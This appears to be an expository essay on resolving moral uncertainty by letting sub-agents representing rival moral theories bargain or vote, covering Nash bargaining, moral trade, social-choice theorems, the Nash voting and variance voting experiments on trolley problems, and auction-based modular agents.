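Each candidate has a problem. Using the worst outcome makes the answer depend on options nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and is torn between a theory that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. Cash transfers score 10 on both theories, vegan leaflets score 20 and 0, and eradicating a disease scores 15 and 9. Suppose he gives the two theories equal credence. The worst outcomes are 10 and 0, so the disease project wins because the product of its gains is 5 ×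 9 = 45, while the product for cash is 0 × 10 = 0. If someone then applies for money to inject rats with random chemicals, which scores −50 and 0, the all-species theory's worst outcome falls to −50. Cash now wins with 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease project. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy is to look for the worst outcome only among options that allow no Pareto improvement, which excludes the rat experiments.

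Doing nothing is a poor fallback when it is one sub-agent's favourite option. If James could push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, the sub-agent representing a theory that forbids pushing would refuse every deal, which amounts to a veto.

Letting each sub-agent spend its own share avoids both problems, but it requires something to divide among them. It also lets a sub-agent threaten to spend its share destructively. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended bargaining theory to cover such threats.

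### Deals between opposed theories

The case that best shows what a deal can add is the fertility and contraception example of Kaczmarek and colleagues, which they call Procreation. The donor, Jane, is giving away her savings and has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. She could fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme, or nets that protect children from malaria. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her money that go to each. The two theories' choice-worthiness functions are

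CW₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m
CW₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m

If the sub-agents, Utilitarian and Anti-natalist, each spend half the money separately, f = c = 0.5 and both functions equal zero.

Predicting each other's moves doesn't help Anti-natalist and Utilitarian, because they are in the same trap as James's sub-agents were over the shared project. If Anti-natalist funds contraception, Utilitarian gets 0 from funding fertility and −3.5 from buying nets. If Anti-natalist buys nets, Utilitarian gets 6.5 from fertility and 3 from nets.

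A binding agreement lets both sub-agents do better. Since the disagreement point is worth zero to both, the Nash solution maximises CW₁ × CW₂, which equals 9m² − 100(f − c)². The first term is largest when all the money goes to nets, and the second can only reduce the product. Jane therefore gives everything to the malaria charity, which is worth 3 to each side. All four disagreement points give this answer here, so it doesn't depend on using the one that Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer.

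Multiplying anti-natalism's numbers by ten gives CW₂ = −100f + 100c + 30m. This makes the product ten times larger for every division of the money, so nets still win. A weighted sum also chooses nets with the original numbers, but with the new ones it puts all the money into contraception, even though neither theory's ranking of the options has changed.

Philosophers had already studied this kind of deal between separate people. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher, who each plan to give $1,000 to opposite sides of the gun control debate. They give the money to Oxfam instead, because both prefer $2,000 for Oxfam to a pair of donations that cancel out. They can benefit from this trade even if they disagree about how effective the campaigns are. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each values the original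 plan the same as a $500 donation to their own side. They should still trade if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

Large differences in power make a complete compromise harder. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) points out that a sub-agent with £1,000 may prefer letting a rival with £1 counteract a little of its work to giving up its favourite cause, and concludes that they will each spend their own money. But Ord's example allows a partial trade. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he and Rebecca could redirect $1,000 each, and he would still give the other $9,000 to gun control. A partial trade also works for Jane. With 80% credence in utilitarianism, spending separately is worth 6 to Utilitarian and −6 to Anti-natalist, so Utilitarian would reject an all-nets deal worth only 3. The Nash solution puts about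 56% into fertility and 44% into nets, which is worth about 6.9 to Utilitarian and −4.3 to Anti-natalist. Both do better than they would by spending separately, and no money goes to contraception.

Sub-agents can also trade different resources. Lloyd imagines Kathleen, who must decide how to use her working hours and her money. Under one theory, the world most needs her to do climate research, and under the other, it most needs her to donate to global health. Each sub-agent starts with a share of her hours and money. The health sub-agent trades some of its hours for the climate sub-agent's money, so Kathleen does more climate research than a proportional division of her time would allow, and all her donations go to global health. Lloyd assumes that she can divide her career without becoming worse at both jobs, which is often false.

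Trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade between people. Rebecca can ask to see Christopher's receipt, but a receipt doesn't show that he would have given to gun control otherwise. James makes both donations himself, so he has less trouble confirming that they were made. But he still has to decide what each sub-agent would have done alone, and a generous guess improves that sub-agent's bargaining position.

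### Choices that cannot be divided

When a choice can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues hold a lottery in which each sub-agent's chance of winning equals the decision-maker's credence in that sub-agent's theory. The winner decides what to do, but before the draw the sub-agents can make contracts about what each will do if it wins. The disagreement point is the draw without any contracts.

This leads to a deal in Mining Safari, where a flooding mine has ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in the other. One sub-agent represents the philosopher Peter Singer's view that all the animals count equally, and the other represents Shelly Kagan's view that a canary counts for less. If the decision-maker gives the two views equal credence, a draw without an agreement is worth (20 + 10)/2 = 15 to Singer's sub-agent and (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5 to Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 to Singer's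 and 8 to Kagan's, so they agree to do that whoever wins the draw, and they avoid the disaster of dividing the bricks.

The margin is thin, though. If credence in Singer's view rises to 60%, the draw is worth 16 to the Singer sub-agent, and a firm promise to block neither shaft offers it no gain over the draw. The Nash solution becomes a lottery with a five-in-six chance of blocking neither and a one-in-six chance of blocking the canaries' shaft. This lottery is worth about 16.7 to Singer and 7.5 to Kagan, compared with 16 and 7 from the draw. The sub-agents can still reach a deal, but the decision-maker now has to randomize to carry it out.

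Sometimes no deal is possible. Suppose James has 10% credence in a theory that requires him to push the man in front of the trolley and 90% in one that forbids it. One sub-agent wants the chance of pushing to be as high as possible and the other wants it as low as possible, so they have nothing to exchange. Taken literally, the model gives James a 10% chance of killing someone in a way he is 90% sure is wrong. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that one of them finds this lottery plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

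They offer an alternative in which the sub-agents bargain as if the draw were real, but James then takes whichever action has the highest probability. He doesn't push the man, and at the mine he blocks neither shaft even at 60% credence. They argue that a theory of what to do should recommend a definite action. This is sensible, but in a single choice where no trade is possible, the alternative gives a theory with 49% credence no more influence than one with 1%, so the model loses the proportionality that motivated it.

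### Is the disagreement point arbitrary?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the disagreement point as something to adjust until the theory gives satisfactory answers. But if James can change the result by changing this imaginary fallback, the bargaining may only reproduce his own assumptions. Ord noted in *Moral Trade* that moral uncertainty has no counterpart to the default that people fall back on when they don't trade.

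Lloyd and Kaczmarek et al. reply that the idea of a market already determines the fallback. People who can't agree on a trade keep what they own, so a sub-agent that can't agree keeps its share. This is better than choosing a disagreement point case by case, and it lets one principle cover both ordinary donations and Procreation. But it is still partly arbitrary, because someone has to decide that property should be allotted by credence and what counts as property. For example, the bricks at the mine look like a resource, yet Kaczmarek et al. have to treat the case as a choice between whole actions to avoid making the worst outcome the default.

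The best defence of using own shares as the disagreement point is probably the intuition that James should divide his money when two theories favour unrelated charities. Some large philanthropists already act on this intuition, but someone who doesn't share it will find the market analogy much less persuasive. Either way, James can recompute the bargain with another disagreement point. If the answer stays the same, as in Procreation, the objection has little practical force.

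### Splitting the pot or tossing a coin

Another objection is that Nash's formula gives the same rank to splitting the money and to tossing a weighted coin for all of it, at least when each theory's utility increases linearly with money.

The Nash formula penalises a plan for being good on one theory and bad on another, but it adds no penalty for a plan that could turn out very well or very badly on both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare two acts when James is equally unsure about two theories and about two states of the world. The first act is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in one state, and the reverse in the other. The second act is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in both states. The weighted sum ranks the acts equally. With the disagreement point set at zero, the Nash formula ranks the first act higher, because its expected value is 1.5 on each theory,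 and √(1.5 × 1.5) = 1.5 is more than √(2 × 1) ≈ 1.41.

One reply is that a theory's utilities already include its attitude to risk. Lloyd's Health sub-agent gets √0.6 ≈ 0.77 from a certain 60% of the money and only 0.6 from a 60% chance of all of it, so it would object to the coin. If both theories really are indifferent between the two, it isn't clear for whose sake James should object. Lloyd is also unsure that indifference is a mistake. However, this reply makes bargaining less necessary for James, because curved utilities can also lead a weighted sum to split the money.

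The marketplace version gives a more practical answer, which is that James splits the money. Without a deal, each sub-agent spends its own share. A coin toss would not improve on that for any of them, so they have no reason to make the contract. The formula still ranks the two plans equally, but James no longer has to use it to choose between them.

### Bargaining or a weighted sum?

A simple argument supports maximising expected choice-worthiness, the weighted sum. When people are unsure about facts, the standard advice is to weight each outcome's value by its probability. The same advice should apply to moral uncertainty if it is the same kind of problem.

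Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt that choosing under moral uncertainty is the same kind of problem as gambling, because a gambler can measure every result in dollars, while rival moral theories may have no common unit. Plant compares two choices. In the first, you can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. In the second, you can save one life or convert someone to a religion that values a conversion as much as a billion lives, but that you think has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. A sum that weights values by their probabilities treats the two choices alike. Plant thinks the gamble is reasonable in the first case but a mistake in the second, because there you are almost certain that the conversion has no value.

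The worry about fanaticism is that a theory with a tiny credence could determine the decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient but knows that about 10¹⁹ are alive. If she multiplies her small credence that they are sentient by that number, she may have to devote nearly all her time and money to them. But if she gives the insect sub-agent a share equal to her credence, it gets almost nothing.

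Bargaining doesn't always prevent fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the condition under which a low-credence theory gets exactly what it wants. Suppose a 99% theory and a 1% theory prefer different options in a two-way choice, and failing to agree is no worse for the 1% theory than its less preferred option. The formula then selects the 1% theory's favourite if the 99% theory would lose more than 99 times as much from failing to agree as from giving in. A sub-agent that would suffer terribly without a deal has a weak bargaining position, however confident James is that it is right. Some philosophers also think that fanaticism is correct, or that every way of avoiding it leads to something worse.

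A related dispute concerns how much morality can demand. George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car. Common-sense morality permits him to buy it or give the money to a malaria charity, but he has some credence in Singer's view that he must give. Since giving is permissible on both views and keeping the money may be seriously wrong, the weighted sum favors giving everything, even if his credence in Singer's view is small. Under the Moral Marketplace Theory, Singer's sub-agent gives away its own share. The common-sense sub-agent is indifferent about the rest, so Kaczmarek and colleagues say George may either give that away too or buy the car.

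That compromise is appealing but conflicts with their own axioms. If common-sense morality really is indifferent, giving all the money away is better for one sub-agent and worse for none, so Pareto optimality would require George to do it. To avoid that demanding conclusion, as they wanted to, they would have to weaken the Pareto axiom so that it covers only deals that help every sub-agent, or accept that common-sense morality gives George some reason to buy the car.

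The weighted sum works better than bargaining when James could learn more about ethics. It lets him calculate the value of study, which might show him that he was about to make a mistake. Plant points out that the sub-agents in a bargain are each certain of their own theory, so none of them sees study as a way to find out the truth. A sub-agent will favour study if it expects to gain credence and oppose it if it expects to lose credence. Bargaining also has trouble with theories that don't handle risk by averaging utilities. Nash's formula doesn't apply to them, so Lloyd uses a different bargaining solution. Bargaining can also give different answers depending on whether James treats two decisions separately or together, a problem the weighted sum generally avoids.

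The closest competitor to bargaining is a method that rescales each theory's utilities to have the same spread, then takes their weighted sum. Like bargaining, it needs no outside exchange rate, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that the two methods behave similarly in many cases. In the version published in 2024, they no longer conclude that bargaining is worse, and they call it an open question which method is better.

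## Choosing a voting rule when sub-agents vote strategically

If James's sub-agents can't reach a deal or won't keep one, he needs another way to turn their preferences into a decision, and the obvious one is a vote. A sub-agent can vote sincerely, for what it likes best, or strategically, for whatever will bring the best final result given how the others vote. Some rules that work well with sincere votes work badly with strategic ones, so James has to predict how his sub-agents would vote under a rule before he can judge it.

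### What no voting rule can do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example in which 34% of voters rank three options x, y, z, another 33% rank them y, z, x, and the remaining 33% rank them z, y, x. Under plurality voting, in which the option with the most first-choice votes wins, x wins even though 66% of voters rank it last. Without z, y beats x by 66% to 34%. So whether x or y wins depends on whether z is available, even though z loses and no voter has changed their mind about x or y.

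The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for ranking three or more options has some defect. No rule can meet all five of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It gives a consistent overall ranking, so if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z.
- It ranks x above y if every voter does (the weak Pareto principle).
- Its ranking of x and y depends only on how the voters rank x and y (independence of irrelevant alternatives, a different condition from Nash's axiom of the same name).
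- It has no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences always prevail.

Plurality voting breaks the independence condition. Majority votes between pairs of options meet every condition except consistency, because they can go round in cycles.

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, but James's sub-agents also have utilities. These don't help much unless they are on a common scale. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) describe a 2006 result by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas about software agents whose parts vote on each action. With three or more actions, Arrow's impossibility result still holds if multiplying one part's utilities by a constant must leave the decision unchanged. A weighted sum avoids this only by assuming that the utilities are comparable.

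The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to voting rules that use rankings, involve no randomness and allow any of three or more options to win. Under every such rule, either one voter is a dictator or some voter will sometimes do better by misreporting its ranking. In the example above, the voters who like z best can make y win by ranking it first, and they prefer y to x. Gibbard also proved a broader version that covers ballots with scores or vote budgets, so James still could not assume that his sub-agents vote sincerely if he used a more sophisticated ballot.

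Neither theorem shows that strategic voting is common or that it makes the result worse. In this example, strategic voting replaces an option that 66% of the voters rank last with one that 66% prefer. But James still has to choose between accepting strategic votes, adding chance to the rule, and working out the votes himself so that the sub-agents have nothing to misreport.

### Proportional chances voting

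Newberry and Ord use proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In a parliament of 100 delegates, each delegate controls exactly one percentage point of probability, whatever the others do, so a delegate that has made no deals always does best by voting sincerely.

The case for proportional chances voting is that it gives even a majority a reason to negotiate before the vote, when delegates may trade votes on different issues, propose new options or agree to back a compromise. Suppose Poverty has 60 delegates and Animals has 40, and James must put all his money into one project. Each side's favourite project is worth 100 to that side and nothing to the other, while a shared project is worth 70 to each. Under plurality voting, Poverty wins with its 60 votes and has no reason to negotiate. Under proportional chances voting, the lottery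 is worth 60 to Poverty and 40 to Animals if they make no deal, so both do better if every delegate votes for the shared project.

The deal has to be binding, though. If Animals casts its 40 votes for the shared project and Poverty breaks its promise, Poverty expects 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88 and Animals expects only 28. Each side does better by breaking the promise whatever the other does, as in the matrix for the shared project at the start. So although the lottery gives delegates a reason to agree to a compromise, it doesn't give them a reason to keep it. Newberry and Ord's model assumes that delegates can rely on their deals.

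### Can the delegates be deceived?

A real lottery will sometimes select an option that almost nobody supports. Like Bostrom, Newberry and Ord avoid this by letting the delegates believe a lottery will decide, while the option with the most votes actually wins. In the 60–40 example, all 100 delegates then vote for the shared project, and James carries it out.

It works less well when the delegates make a deal that benefits both sides under a lottery but not under a plurality vote. Suppose Poverty has 80 delegates and Animals has 20. Poverty expects 80 from the lottery, so it won't give up its favourite entirely for a project worth 70. But both sides gain if Animals casts all its votes for the shared project and Poverty adds 20. Poverty's favourite then has a 60% chance and the shared project has 40%, which is worth 88 to Poverty and 28 to Animals. When James enacts the option with the most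 votes, Poverty gets its favourite and Animals gets nothing.

False beliefs about the voting rule can also split the votes of delegates who nearly agree. Suppose James has 18% credence in a theory that favours option X, and 16.4% in each of five theories that favour A, B, C, D and E respectively. Those five theories consider their favourites almost equally good and X a disaster. Their delegates wrongly believe that a lottery weighted by votes will decide, so they see no gain in uniting behind A, since X would still have an 18% chance. They vote separately, and X wins the plurality although James is 82% sure that it is a disaster. Delegates who knew the real rule would unite. A runoff between the two leading options would also prevent this result.

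Newberry and Ord grant that members of a real parliament would see through James's trick, at least over time. Sub-agents that model the procedure accurately would do so quickly. The probability that an option with 60% of the votes would win 20 lotteries in a row is 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000. After seeing 20 such wins, a sub-agent that began 99% sure of the lottery, and thought plurality voting was the only alternative, would be more than 99% sure of plurality voting. A sub-agent that could inspect the procedure would never be fooled. One that learns from rewards needs no belief about the rule, because training reinforces whatever votes get results under the real one. In each case, Poverty would go back to winning every decision with its 60 votes.

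Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary delegates are ignorant, and they add that stipulations could also avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite problem. Stipulation is enough if James only wants advice, but it doesn't help anyone predict or control sub-agents that learn. An engineer could run a real lottery during training and switch to plurality voting afterwards, but the compromises would last only until the sub-agents learned more or detected the switch.

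### How Nash voting works

Ecoffet and Lehman dropped the assumption of ignorance and trained sub-agents to vote as effectively as they could. Their algorithm, Nash voting, runs as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, which is one run through a problem, the system gives every sub-agent the same vote budget.
2. At each time step, every sub-agent receives the state of the world, the credences and its remaining budget as inputs. It gives each available action a number, positive for a vote in favour and negative for a vote against.
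3. The system deducts the cost of these votes. In the main experiments, the cost is the sum of their absolute values, so a vote of −2 costs as much as a vote of 2. If a sub-agent overspends, the system shrinks its votes to fit what is left, and the sub-agent has no votes for the rest of the episode.
4. The system multiplies each sub-agent's votes by the credence in its theory, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total.
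5. Each sub-agent receives its own theory's utility for what happened, and the next step begins.
6. After each batch of experience, a learning algorithm adjusts every sub-agent's voting to increase its own total utility, given how the others currently vote.

The training aims at a Nash equilibrium, which gives the method its name.

The sub-agents were small neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each, trained for ten million time steps in simple grid worlds where the agent could move in four directions. The number of people on the main track, X, varied between 1 and 10. Ecoffet and Lehman then ran one episode for every combination of 300 credence levels and 300 values of X, and plotted which action won. Because credences are an input to the networks, a designer can change them without retraining the system.

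The table gives the utilities in the trolley problems. Not every problem included every action.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards one person | Divert towards two people | Do nothing | Trigger "doomsday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −1 | −2 | −X | −300 |
| Rule-based | −4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −10 |
| Altered rule-based | −1 | not used | −4 | 0 | not used |

### What the trained voters did

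In the classic trolley problem, the agent can divert the trolley from X people towards one person, or do nothing. If X is barely above 1, diverting is only slightly better according to the utilitarian theory, so the rule-based theory should usually prevail. If X is 10, even a modest credence in utilitarianism seems enough to justify diverting. Under Nash voting, the sub-agents spent all their votes whatever X was, so the theory with the higher credence always won.

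When two consecutive problems shared one vote budget, the sub-agents sometimes saved votes for the second. Diverting in the second problem would save, on average, 4.5 more people than it harmed, so a utilitarian sub-agent that faces X = 2 in the first can expect to gain more by saving its votes. The action chosen in the first problem came to depend somewhat on X, although the boundary between the two actions was irregular.

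In the double trolley problem, the earlier test in which the agent could also push a man, Nash voting almost never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley towards two people. With X = 10, that compromise would have given the utilitarian theory eight of the nine points between its worst and best outcomes, and the rule-based theory would have lost one of its four points.

A single vote shows why the compromise failed. Suppose each sub-agent has a budget of one, and credence is 51% in the rule-based theory and 49% in utilitarianism. If the rule-based sub-agent spends its whole budget on doing nothing, that action gets a weighted score of 0.51. The utilitarian sub-agent can add up to 0.49 to diverting, subtract up to 0.49 from doing nothing, or split its budget between the two, but doing nothing still wins in each case. The stronger sub-agent can guarantee its favourite action, so it has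 no reason to compromise.

The system sometimes compromised when Ecoffet and Lehman hid the opponent's identity in training by randomly assigning each network one of the three theories in the table. The altered rule-based theory treats pushing as minor and diverting as serious. It is there to reverse which action the opponent ranks worst, and is not meant to be plausible. In the final tests, utilitarianism always faced the ordinary rule-based theory.

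This resembles Newberry and Ord's device, except that the uncertainty was real while the networks were learning. The uncertainty became a kind of deception only in the tests, when the opponent never varied. Networks that kept learning against that one opponent would probably have stopped compromising, since the networks with a known opponent had learned not to compromise.

### Variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman's other method takes the ballot away from the sub-agents. Variance voting calculates each theory's votes from its true utilities, rescaled so that every theory has the same average spread. In state s, the system takes the action a with the highest value of

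Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

Cᵢ is the credence in theory i. Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total utility under theory i if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its joint policy. μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions, so an action gets a positive vote if it is better than average. σᵢ² measures how much Qᵢ varies between actions, averaged over the states the agent encounters. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero when Qᵢ never varies between actions.

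The rule is sensitive to stakes because it averages over states. If the classic problem were a single choice, with X equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10, σ would be about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for the rule-based theory. Assuming equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley when X = 10, because utilitarianism's votes for the two actions differ by 9/2.6 ≈ 3.5, while the rule-based theory's differ by 1/0.5 = 2 in the other direction. When X = 3, the utilitarian difference is about 0.8, so the agent does nothing. If the system calculated σ separately for each X, the utilitarian difference would always be 2, and the number of people would again make no difference.

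Variance voting also finds compromises. In a one-choice version of the double trolley problem with X = 5, the formula selects diverting whenever credence in utilitarianism is between about 31% and 80%. With X = 10, the lower limit falls to about 14%. The trained system took several moves to act, so these figures don't match its boundaries exactly, but it also diverted when credences were fairly close, and did so more often as X rose.

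The formula follows from Nash voting under three assumptions. A sub-agent must cast votes of the form (Q − β)/α, so it can shift and stretch its true utilities but not distort them. Each vote uses an amount of the sub-agent's budget equal to the vote's square, and the sequence of states is fixed. Changing β shifts the votes for all actions equally, which can't affect the winner, so the sub-agent sets β to the average μ, which uses the least budget. It then casts the strongest votes it can by reducing α as far as the budget allows, to the square root of the average variance.

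Once the variances settle, the rule is a weighted sum with weights Cᵢ/σᵢ, so if every theory prefers the same action, the rule chooses it. The rule extends the rescaled weighted sum, an alternative to bargaining, to a series of decisions.

Each theory needs realistic expectations about which theory will control later moves. In another version of the problem, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man. The lie itself doesn't matter under utilitarianism, and under the rule-based theory it is wrong but much less wrong than pushing. Lying and then not pushing is pointless according to both theories, but an agent using Q-learning, a standard method, often did exactly that. Q-learning estimated the value of lying as if utilitarianism would control the next move too, but the rule-based theory then outvoted it.

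Russell and Zimdars (2003) had already found, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, that local Q-learning gives poor joint behaviour when a system adds up its sub-agents' values. Sarsa avoids this problem by learning from the action the whole agent takes next. Ecoffet and Lehman used Sarsa in their version of variance voting, and the pointless lie almost disappeared.

### The doomsday option

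Variance voting satisfies the Pareto condition, so Arrow's theorem suggests that it may violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ecoffet and Lehman found such a violation by adding a "doomsday" action to the classic trolley problem. This action is far worse than the others under both theories, and the agent never took it. But adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley.

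The extra option widens utilitarianism's scale far more than the rule-based theory's. In the one-choice version, it raises σ from about 2.6 to 140 for utilitarianism, and from 0.5 to 4.5 for the rule-based theory. With X = 10, the normalized difference between diverting and doing nothing falls from 3.5 to 0.06 for utilitarianism, but only from 2 to 0.22 for the rule-based theory. In effect, most of utilitarianism's voting power now goes to opposing an option that would never have been chosen. As a result, an agent with equal credence in the two theories now lets the trolley hit ten people.

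Removing the doomsday option before the vote would fix this case, since both theories rank it last. But if James had even a little credence in a third theory that favoured doomsday, he would have to put it back. The doomsday option did not affect Nash voting, because the sub-agents had no reason to use votes on it. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives but not the Pareto condition, though they have proved neither.

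The same example shows how a sub-agent could gain by misreporting its utilities. Suppose credence in utilitarianism is 80% and X = 10. If both sub-agents report honestly, diverting the trolley narrowly wins under the one-choice formula. If the rule-based sub-agent reports −1 for doomsday instead of −10, the spread of its utilities shrinks, which makes its vote against diverting almost ten times stronger. The agent then does nothing, as that sub-agent wanted. The lie carries little risk, because utilitarianism's votes are enough to block doomsday. Variance voting is safe from strategic voting only if the designer can obtain the true utilities without relying on the sub-agents' reports.

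### How far to trust the experiments

Nash voting was often unstable. The boundaries between actions kept moving during training when two problems shared a budget, when the opponent was unknown, and in the guard problem. In an experiment that repeated the double trolley problem with one budget, the boundaries never settled, and it is unclear whether a stable equilibrium exists. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, and for the unstable cases in their main results, they picked the plot they thought best represented the equilibrium.

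Economists usually prefer quadratic voting, but quadratic costs made training less stable in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments. The system sometimes diverted the trolley in the double problem. Ecoffet and Lehman attributed this to bad training, though it looked like a compromise, because the system also chose the pointless lie in the guard problem.

Variance voting was steadier, with one case that oscillated around its equilibrium. In principle, it can still fail to settle. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a problem in which two theories with equal credence favor different first moves. Whichever move the agent makes leads to a state that increases the variance of the theory that favored it. That theory's votes become weaker, so the other theory wins the next time, and the policy switches back and forth forever. Choosing each move half the time would solve this example. They outlined an algorithm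 that might learn to do so but didn't test it.

The finding that a single vote fails to produce a compromise is better supported than these problems suggest, since the arithmetic with 51% and 49% gives the same result without any training. The evidence that hidden opponents or shared budgets help is weaker because it comes from unstable runs with two theories, a few actions and hand-picked utilities.

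If James is only imagining his sub-agents, he knows their utilities and can use variance voting. He should settle the list of options first, and check whether dropping options nobody would choose changes the result. If the sub-agents cast their own votes, Nash voting better predicts what they will do. A designer who wants them to compromise could give them one voting budget to spread over many decisions, or hold a real lottery and let them make binding deals beforehand.

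### Earlier and later designs

Engineers built agents with competing parts long before anyone applied the idea to moral theories. In *W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995), several selfish learners share one robot, and the one that would lose most by not being obeyed takes control. For example, a food-seeking part has a weight of 10 when the robot is carrying nothing and 5 when it has food. A part that always heads for the nest has a constant weight of 9, so the robot fetches food and takes it home. Russell and Zimdars replaced this contest with an arbitrator that picks the action with the highest total value. Simpkins and Isbell showed that adding values can work badly when they are on different scales. In their simulation of a rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf, the summing method did worse when they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten. They avoided this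 with a separate learner that had its own reward and chose which module to obey. That learner is a dictator in Arrow's sense, and somebody has to decide what it should value. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) found in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* that an agent with a separate learner for each bodily need learned from less experience than a single network did.

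In their work on moral uncertainty, Szabo and Modgil (2026, *Accounting for Context*) change the inputs to the vote by letting the credence in a moral theory vary between actions. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade, which can save either one patient or a store of insulin. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot can't forecast well, so they reduce the credence in utilitarianism when evaluating the option of saving the insulin.

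Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules violates the weak Pareto principle when the credence in a theory can vary between options. Suppose utilitarianism scores the insulin 10 and the patient 8, and a rule-based theory scores them 2 and 1. With equal credences, the insulin wins by 6 to 4.5. If the robot cuts utilitarianism's credence for the insulin to a tenth of its previous value, then rescales the credences to add up to one, the insulin's score falls to about 2.7. The patient now wins, although both theories score the insulin higher. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a relative of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the total, and argue that it isn't necessarily a fault. It may be simpler to include the doubt about the blockade in utilitarianism's forecast, so that the robot can be unsure about the insulin without becoming less confident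 in the theory.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks moral theories and scores each plan by how unacceptable it is. In its test case, Hal needs insulin that belongs to Carla. When the theory that counts Hal's welfare and the one that counts Carla's had equal rank, the planner chose to steal the insulin because Hal's life was in greater danger. The plan's unacceptability score was still above zero, which marks the case as a moral dilemma. Planning took longer with more moral considerations.

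The recent method closest to Nash voting is an auction. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) gives each objective its own selfish policy, which bids for control of the agent over the next few steps. The highest bidder acts. To discourage inflated bids, the system subtracts a penalty proportional to a policy's bid from its reward. One version penalizes only the winner, and the other penalizes every bidder.

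Shabadi and Mallik analyse the equilibrium of a single round using each policy's control gain, which is how much better off it would be winning than losing. When only the winner pays, the policy with the largest gain wins in any equilibrium without random bids, provided its lead and the maximum bid are both large enough. When everyone pays and there are at least three policies, bids are random, and the policy with the largest gain wins with probability 1 − G₂/(2G₁), where G₁ and G₂ are the two largest gains. This probability is 60% if the gains are 10 and 8, and 90% if they are 10 and 2.

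The auctions were tested on two Atari games and on a simulated robot that feeds cats before they wander off. Scores are averages over ten training runs. In the cat-feeding task, the score is the number of requests met minus the number that expired.

| Method | Cat feeding | Assault | Air-raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, every bidder pays | 72.5 | 576.6 | 3,870 |
| Auction, only the winner pays | 49.4 | 556.1 | 3,903 |
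| Single policy (best version) | −14.2 | 358.6 | 3,549 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 | 310.8 | 2,438 |

The single policy's Air-raid scores varied so much between runs that little can be concluded from the difference between its scores and the auctions'. In the cat problem, policies trained with eight cats still worked with 14. Without bid penalties, every policy overbid and performance suffered.

These results are much stronger evidence than the trolley experiments that competing parts can run one agent well. But the auction doesn't face the problem that led Ecoffet and Lehman to vote budgets, which is that different moral theories may measure utility on different scales. Feeding one cat is worth as much as feeding another, and the penalties are in the same units as the rewards. If one moral theory's utilities were ten times larger, its policy could gain from bidding ten times more. The auction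 can also neglect large groups, as Shabadi and Mallik point out. If the most urgent cat is alone in one corner and the rest are together in another, the robot may go to the single cat even when feeding the others would do more good overall.

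## Finding who gains from the agenda

### A cycle among three sub-agents

The order in which James considers his options can change the result, even if the options and the sub-agents stay the same. Suppose he adds a third sub-agent, Future, to represent a theory that gives priority to future generations, and now finds all three theories equally likely. He has to fund one of three projects, A, B or C.

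- Poverty ranks them A, B, C.
- Animals ranks them B, C, A.
- Future ranks them C, A, B.

A beats B by two votes to one, with the support of Poverty and Future. B beats C with the votes of Poverty and Animals, and C beats A with the votes of Animals and Future. In this majority cycle, no project beats every other in a head-to-head vote (there is no Condorcet winner), so whichever one James picks, a majority would prefer another.

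Suppose James puts A against B and then puts the winner against C. If the sub-agents vote sincerely, A beats B, C beats A, and James funds C. Sub-agents that look ahead start from the last vote and work backwards:

1. If A wins the first vote, A faces C in the last vote and C wins.
2. If B wins the first vote, B faces C in the last vote and B wins.
3. The first vote is therefore really a choice between C and B.
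4. Poverty and Animals both prefer B to C, so they vote for B in the first round, and B goes on to win.

Poverty votes against its favourite project because supporting it would lead to its least favourite. The other two orders give similar reversals.

| First vote | Winner then faces | Result if sub-agents vote sincerely | Result if they look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
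| C against A | B | B | A |

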